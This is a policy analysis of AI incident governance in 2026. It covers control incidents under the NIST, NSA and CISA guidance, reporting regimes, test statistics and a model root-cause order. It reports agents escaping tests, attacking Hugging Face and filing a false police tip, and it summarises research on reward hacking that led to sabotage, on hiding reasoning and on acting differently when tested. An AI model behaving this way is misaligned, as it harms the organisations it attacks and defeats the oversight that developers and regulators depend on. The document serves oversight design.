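Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, some of which might show why an incident happened. But its job is to decide whether a company broke the law, and a company can comply with the law without anyone understanding its agents.

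### A broad definition with no duty attached

On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure from cyberattacks.

The guidance introduces the term *control incident*, which, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, means an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits on the task or the measures meant to keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an event in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page is not primarily a control incident. A *control near-miss*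 is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. Anthropic's 20 visa applications harmed no one, but Hoefer thinks they look much like a control incident, because the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment. The false police tip is a little harder to classify, since Anthropic had not told the model to leave forms alone. It would probably still count, because the definition includes limits that the operator only implied.

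The state laws make reporting mandatory but cover almost none of the incidents of 2026. Most of those incidents fall under the guidance, which doesn't require anyone to report them. A regulator would want the mandatory rules to have the wider coverage. The EU's rules fall somewhere between the two, since it is unclear whether their definition of an incident includes a break-in at another company.

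### What the guidance asks for before a restart

The guidance is more detailed about investigations than any of the laws. It advises developers to preserve the model itself, the intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment and the logs, including actions the agent attempted and the system refused. It also recommends that people verify the key facts, and that any AI model used in the analysis come from a different family than the one under investigation. METR's investigation at OpenAI would not have met that last recommendation, because it relied on one of the models involved in the attack.

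The guidance also calls for a root-cause analysis, Hoefer reports, and for several checks before the agents run again. The developer should:

- rebuild the system from copies it has verified, and patch or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown controls work
- check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did
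- write an after-action report and record what risk remains

Senior leaders should let training or testing resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The condition for restarting Davis-Besse was similar, except that the regulator had to be satisfied rather than the company's own managers.

Replaying a recording of the agent's actions is a good test of the controls, and it doesn't depend on knowing the cause of the incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains a difficulty that came up at a NIST workshop in May, which is that investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. A replay avoids this because the recorded actions are the same each time. But a successful replay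 shows only that the controls would stop those particular actions, and the next agent may find another way out.

One recommendation is that, if an incident happens during training, the developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. A model punished whenever monitors catch it cheating might learn to avoid the monitors and keep cheating. The recommendation has no equivalent in the older industries, where repairing equipment does not teach it to hide faults.

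The guidance sets no deadline for any of this work. Under the guidance, developers should notify affected organisations and meet any legal reporting duties, and may then share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. They should tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, criticises the guidance for being written for developers and giving too little help to the organisations that agents attack. The criticism of its scope is fair, although the author's company works in this market. The guidance does tell developers to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff, whereas reports under the EU's timetable and the state deadlines go to an authority, not to the victims.

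Lawyers may limit how much developers write down. The guidance does not address legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. National Law Review advises companies to consider putting investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction to preserve privilege. It also predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A developer could therefore face criticism in court for not investigating, yet have good reason to keep any investigation confidential. NHTSA's consent order with Takata barred the company from claiming privilege over its account of the ruptures, but no AI regulator has an equivalent rule.

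### The position in December 2026

| Regime | When must the authority be told? | When must the cause be explained? | Can the authority order correction or restrict the model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | No fixed date | Yes, including restrictions on the EU market and fines | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; reach over testing disputed |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks | In the final report, within 60 days after resolution | Only through the Act | Voluntary; OpenAI and Anthropic have signed |
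| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No date | Not through the reporting duty | In force |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | No date | Not through the reporting duty | Start of 2027 |
| White House task force | Immediately | No date | No clear statutory power | Demand made in October; reporting process assigned to Emil Michael |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Voluntary reports, after any the law requires | No date, but it calls for a root-cause analysis | No; the company's leaders decide on restart | Voluntary since 16 October |

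To prepare for more cases, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. Mätzler wrote on 2 December that the Office took a cooperative approach before August but now expects developers to have their documents in order already.

In the United States, NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. People at a workshop in May warned that an AI agent's failure may unfold faster than staff can respond. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline could be too slow for such failures.

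The European case will probably be the first to show how much a regulator can learn under these rules. If OpenAI or Anthropic disputes the Commission's reading of the Act, the AI Office may not get a full answer about why the agents attacked until the courts decide whether it can ask about a model in testing.

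## Could a regulator order a frontier AI developer to find a cause by a date?

Even if the courts let the AI Office ask about models in testing, a deadline will help only if the developer can find out why its agents misbehaved. Some of that work is easier than explaining a burst pipe, because a developer can record everything an agent does, run the same test thousands of times and stop a model within minutes. But the cause may lie in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which nobody can yet interpret reliably. A regulator could therefore set firm dates for preserving evidence, running particular tests and reporting the results, but it should not count on the developer knowing the cause by the last date.

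### What software makes easier

The interim restriction is the easiest of the six features compared earlier to apply to frontier AI. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, while carmakers took years to replace Takata's inflators. A developer can also restrict only some of a model's uses, for instance by letting it answer questions but cutting off its access to software tools.

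Software is also easy to copy, so a developer can overlook a version, as OpenAI did in July. If a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

Evidence of an AI failure can survive much better than evidence did in Boeing's batteries. The failed part is a model stored as a file, so investigators can run it as often as they like without wearing it out. If the developer kept the records, they can also restart an agent from just before it misbehaved, with the same history, and see how often it does the same thing again. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that the memory systems of current agents may not record enough for an investigation.

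Even a complete log may not explain what happened, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models questions that contained hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans, but investigators can't assume that agents in future incidents will.

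### Thirty thousand clean runs

Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment once in 10,000 runs. The developer changes something and wants to show that the rate is now lower. If the rate were still 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no breakouts in *n* runs would be

P(no breakouts) = (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

To bring that chance down to 5%, the developer needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

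After about 30,000 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The rule is the same as for quiet periods, with runs in place of days. JR East could only wait to see whether its trains separated again, but an AI developer can start its runs whenever it likes. If it ran 1,200 agents at a time, about the number that METR found on the message board, 25 batches would be enough. At an assumed $10 a run, the test would cost $300,000.

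The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance, or it could keep running tests until the results look good. To allow for one breakout, it needs about 47,400 runs. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, it needs about three million runs without that behaviour, which would cost $30 million at the same price per run.

A behaviour seen once in 10,000 runs may also be rarer than that. If its true rate was already 1 in 100,000 before the fix, a useless fix would still have a 74% chance of passing the test. The developer should therefore first run the old model many more times to measure how often it misbehaves. Even a rate just below 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because at a million runs a day it would mean almost 100 breakouts a day.

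The formula also assumes that each run is independent, but the agents in July were exchanging messages. If the behaviour depends on the group, each run has to include the whole group. Thirty thousand runs with 1,200 agents each would be 36 million agent runs, which is no longer cheap.

The hardest problem is that test conditions may differ from real use and the model may notice the difference. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models may well be better at this. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them, 30,000 clean runs show only that its failure rate in real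 use is below 1 in 5,000. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no evidence about its failure rate in real use.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation, which is just as dangerous as the reverse. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and two of them broke into real companies. A regulator should therefore ask for runs under several conditions, including some that closely copy the original incident and some in which the model has good reason to think its actions are real.

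### How far researchers can trace a behaviour

Researchers have had most success tracing a model's behaviour to its causes by changing its training and seeing what happens. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class, the effect disappeared. It therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not just on the flaws.

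*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, describes a case closer to the 2026 incidents. They trained a model in some of Anthropic's real coding environments where it was possible to cheat. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of later tests it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away. Someone who saw only the sabotage would probably not have guessed that a line in the instructions could make so much difference.

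Reading the cause directly from the parameters is harder. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal steps by which a Claude model produced particular answers, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Those prompts were short, while an agent's work can run to hundreds of pages.

Whether investigators can find a cause depends heavily on their access to the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This is encouraging for a regulator that can demand access, but the researchers had planted a single goal, so the teams had a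 definite answer to find. A real incident may have several causes, and there may be no known answer to check the findings against.

These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, and the tools have probably improved since. In 2026, Anthropic applied the same approach to a problem much like the real incidents, in an experiment with 80 flawed training environments. To show what caused a real incident, a developer would have to start from a version of the model saved before the suspect part of training, repeat that part without the suspected cause, and see whether the behaviour still appears. This could be expensive for a large model, and it is impossible if nobody saved the earlier version.

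No one has settled what would count as proof of a cause, either. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), there is no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time. A regulator could use Hopkins's "but-for" test, which doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's parameters. The developer would name a cause, remove it and show that the behaviour stops.

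### Models that retire before the report is due

PHMSA could give South Bow 90 days because the Keystone pipeline would still be there afterwards. AI models change much faster than pipelines. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A developer under an order could retire the model and argue that the cause no longer matters.

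Finding the cause would usually still be useful after a developer replaces the model. Three different Claude models broke into outside systems under similar conditions, so replacing one with another would not have solved the problem. Developers also reuse training environments, monitoring tools and test networks from one model to the next. An order should therefore apply to any later model that uses the same suspect environments, tools or networks, just as PHMSA's pressure cut applied to every section of the Keystone pipeline with the same kind of seam.

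### Thousands of incidents and few inspectors

A regulator could not issue an order for each of the tens of thousands of cases under review in 2026. It would need a narrow trigger for issuing one, and there are few precedents to copy. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding which AI incidents call for international coordination, so they proposed some. Sidhu and colleagues list a more basic problem, deciding whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

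Grouping the smaller cases would help. Financial regulators already make firms combine their incident records to look for common root causes, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A developer could combine its own records every month and investigate the largest or most dangerous group without waiting for a regulator's order.

The number of serious cases is more manageable. Manifold Security counted 59 public ones in 15 months. METR's team spent 18 person-days investigating the Hugging Face attack, and at that rate, investigating all 59 would have taken about four people working full-time. But METR's investigation was brief. If a proper one took ten times as many person-days, the regulator would need about 40 people, which is a large but possible team.

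Finding 40 people with the right skills may be harder than paying them. The Future Society (2026) concluded in its report on a roundtable in Athens that the capacity to respond to AI incidents "exists on paper only". In a related criticism, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that a blueprint for federal AI rules hosted on OpenAI's website relies on audits and severe-risk evaluations without stating their prerequisites.

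Outside investigators could fill some of the gap. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. For an investigation, the regulator should choose the evaluator and the developer should pay, because a developer that picks its own investigator can decide not to rehire them.

Investigators also need more access than developers have been willing to give. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given less in practice, partly to protect their intellectual property. That worry is legitimate, but an order could let investigators see everything and limit what they publish, just as PHMSA's inspectors could watch the tests on Keystone's pipe without publishing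 South Bow's trade secrets.

### What a candid report can cost

Fear of liability is likely to make AI developers cautious too. As Hoefer points out, the details that make an incident report useful could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

Aviation offers a partial solution. The EU requires people to report safety problems, but its rules remove identifying details and protect those who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites these rules as evidence that a regulator can require reports without punishing the people who make them. American law also bars anyone from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. India's AI guidelines take a similar approach, separating the national incident database from any threat of penalty.

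The protection should cover the developer's analysis but not the underlying facts. Hugging Face could still obtain the logs of the attack and sue over the damage, but it could not quote OpenAI's own explanation of its mistakes in court. The protection would be limited, because lawyers could still reconstruct much of what happened from the logs. A developer that lied or destroyed evidence would lose it.

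There is also a case for sending near-miss reports to a separate body. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares systems run by regulators with those run by agencies that have no power to punish. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, wants to keep information sharing, incident reporting and incident response distinct, because a combined system might do none of them well. Separation seems right for near misses, but after a break-in at another company, the regulator needs the facts itself to decide whether the tests can continue.

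### A model order

The order below specifies the six features for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Most regulators would need a new law to issue it.

| Feature | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent enters an outside system without permission, or agents get past the developer's controls twice within 90 days without an established cause |
| Interim restriction | No tool use by the model, or by any model trained in the same environments, except in sealed tests for the investigation |
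| Date | Separate dates for evidence, a list of possible causes, test results and a final report on day 90, then monthly updates if the cause is still unknown |
| Standard of proof | The developer reproduces the behaviour, removes the proposed cause and completes an agreed number of clean runs |
| Reviewer | The regulator, with outside investigators whom it chooses and the developer pays |
| Default consequence | The restriction continues until the developer finds the cause or shows that its safeguards work without knowing it |

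The developer would have to report a triggering event within 24 hours, the limit that *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests for the most severe incidents. The trigger for repeated incidents would have to count breakouts during hacking tests, because staff can mistake a breakout for part of the test.

The regulator should not rely entirely on the developer's alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Reports from organisations that agents attack should therefore also be able to trigger the order.

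Some of the clean runs should use tests that the developer has not seen. Otherwise, the developer could train the model to pass the tests or avoid the monitors without removing the cause. The order should penalise the developer for missing deadlines for evidence or making false statements, but not for honestly reporting that the cause is unknown.

### Hugging Face, day by day

If a regulator had issued the order on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its agents' role, it would have run like this:

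| Day | Date | What the order would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 July | Stop the tests; save the model, its earlier versions and all logs | OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym the day before |
| 2 | 23 July | A list of every running copy, signed by a named executive | OpenAI reported shutting down the main model's family but had missed a version |
| 7 | 28 July | Raw logs to the investigators; first interviews with on-call staff and managers | OpenAI found the missed version the next day |
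| 14 | 4 August | A list of possible causes, with a test that could rule out each one | OpenAI was still investigating |
| 30 | 20 August | Results of the first reruns, and of replaying the attack against the new controls | OpenAI published its report six days later, without results from such reruns |
| 90 | 19 October | A final report and an improvement plan with dates and names | OpenAI had by then disclosed more incidents |

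The order would mainly have helped on days 14 and 30, when OpenAI would have had to propose and then run the experiments missing from its report, such as a rerun with only solvable tasks. Investigators could also have tested METR's explanation by telling the agents that nobody would check how they got their answers. The order would not have made OpenAI stop much sooner, and it might not have produced a faster report.

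The early interviews would have covered the weakest part of OpenAI's report, its account of the decisions to continue the test in June and restart it in July. Explaining those decisions might have taken a second investigation, as it did at Davis-Besse, but by day 30 the regulator would at least have known who made them and what those people knew at the time.

On day 61, an agent escaped during another OpenAI training run. The order could have prevented this escape only if that run shared training environments with the July model. A restriction on the July model alone would not have prevented it.

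The repeat trigger might have prevented the attack itself. Agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and on 5 July OpenAI found that they had taken control of a shared service. As this would have been the second event within 90 days, OpenAI would have had to report it by 6 July, a day before it restarted the tests, and the restriction would have applied automatically. This is easier to see in hindsight, and it assumes that staff would have reported the event honestly and on time. But they would not have needed to know the cause or predict that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

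### If nobody finds the cause

On day 90 the developer may have no convincing explanation. The regulator then has three main options.

Continued restriction is the simplest option. The developer bears the cost of delay, as the plant's owner did during the Davis-Besse shutdown. This works best while the developer still needs the model. Once a newer model has replaced it, the developer loses almost nothing unless the restriction also covers the successor. But if it covers every successor, one unexplained incident could stop much of a company's work for years. The developer would then have a strong reason to name any plausible cause, so the regulator would have to insist on the clean runs.

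Withdrawing a model resembles Takata's recall, but is much easier if the model runs on the developer's own servers. It makes sense for a model already on sale if its failures could kill people and no safeguard can contain them. But withdrawal leaves in place the training methods that may have caused the problem, and customers lose a tool they may depend on. If the developer deletes the model instead of just taking it off the market, investigators also lose their best evidence.

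The third option is to let the model return under safeguards that work whatever the cause is. This was the FAA's reasoning on the 787. The closest equivalent to the battery's steel enclosure is a sealed test environment with no route to the internet. A developer could test the environment by forcing a failure, as Boeing did. Anthropic has already trained a model that tries to break out, so it could put such a model in the new environment and see whether it escapes. The developer would have to repeat the test for each stronger model, because AI models, unlike batteries, might get better at escaping.

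This works only while the model can be kept isolated. A coding agent or an assistant that books flights has to reach the outside world, and nobody can list everything it might do there. For those uses, the developer could require a person to approve risky actions or limit the agent to certain websites, but these safeguards are weaker than isolation.

The best default therefore seems to be to keep the model restricted and let the developer apply to return it to use under safeguards. The regulator could approve sealed internal tests fairly soon, but require much stronger evidence before letting the model use tools in public. It should still be able to order the model's withdrawal in the worst cases.

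### Who wants which powers

The leading proposals focus more on reporting, testing and the power to stop a model than on deadlines for explaining an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for some of the strongest powers. In June 2026 he said the government should be able to block the deployment of models with unacceptable risks, and compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including limits on how quickly AI systems can improve themselves. He still opposes a complete pause.

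By then Amodei also wanted the government to be able to stop developers from training a model or using it internally. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that such decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary judgements. Power over training and internal use matters for root-cause orders because many of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing, where a power to block releases would not have helped. Amodei would also make developers disclose serious incidents, and he opposes giving companies immunity from lawsuits just because they followed the rules.

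OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each new level of capability, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026). This is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

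A developer would need both a safety case before training and an investigation after an incident. The safety case would put the burden of proof on the developer before anything goes wrong, which is better than waiting for an incident. But an incident is often the first evidence that a safety case is wrong. Boeing's safety case for its original battery, for example, relied on a bad test.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the think tank GovAI, recommends covering near misses and encouraging early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the Hugging Face attack to argue for stronger duties to share information. Both proposals would give a regulator more of the facts it needs to decide when an order is worthwhile.

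Companies can already set their own dates. Anthropic, for example, has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. A public order with an outside reviewer would address both objections.

Some critics distrust the regulator more than the companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and lets the largest developers write rules that keep out competitors. The danger is greatest when officials can block any model they consider too risky. A root-cause order is narrower because it requires a particular incident and the developer can get the restriction lifted by meeting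 a published test. Paying for investigators could still be hard for a small company, so the regulator might have to cover part of the bill.

Another good reason for caution is that laws written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, which Amodei says is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules. A root-cause order partly avoids these problems because it responds to an incident that has already happened. But the hospitals' experience with 60-day reports shows that a rule about actual incidents can also produce pointless paperwork.

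The political obstacles in the United States are considerable. President Trump's order in June relied on developers voluntarily giving the government access to their models. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals.

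A settlement may be quicker than a new law. NHTSA got its unusual powers over Takata by settling alleged violations, and California is now suing OpenAI. If they settle, the state could ask for tests with deadlines, outside investigators and a restriction that lasts until the work is done. A settlement would bind only OpenAI, but it would show whether a developer can meet these terms.
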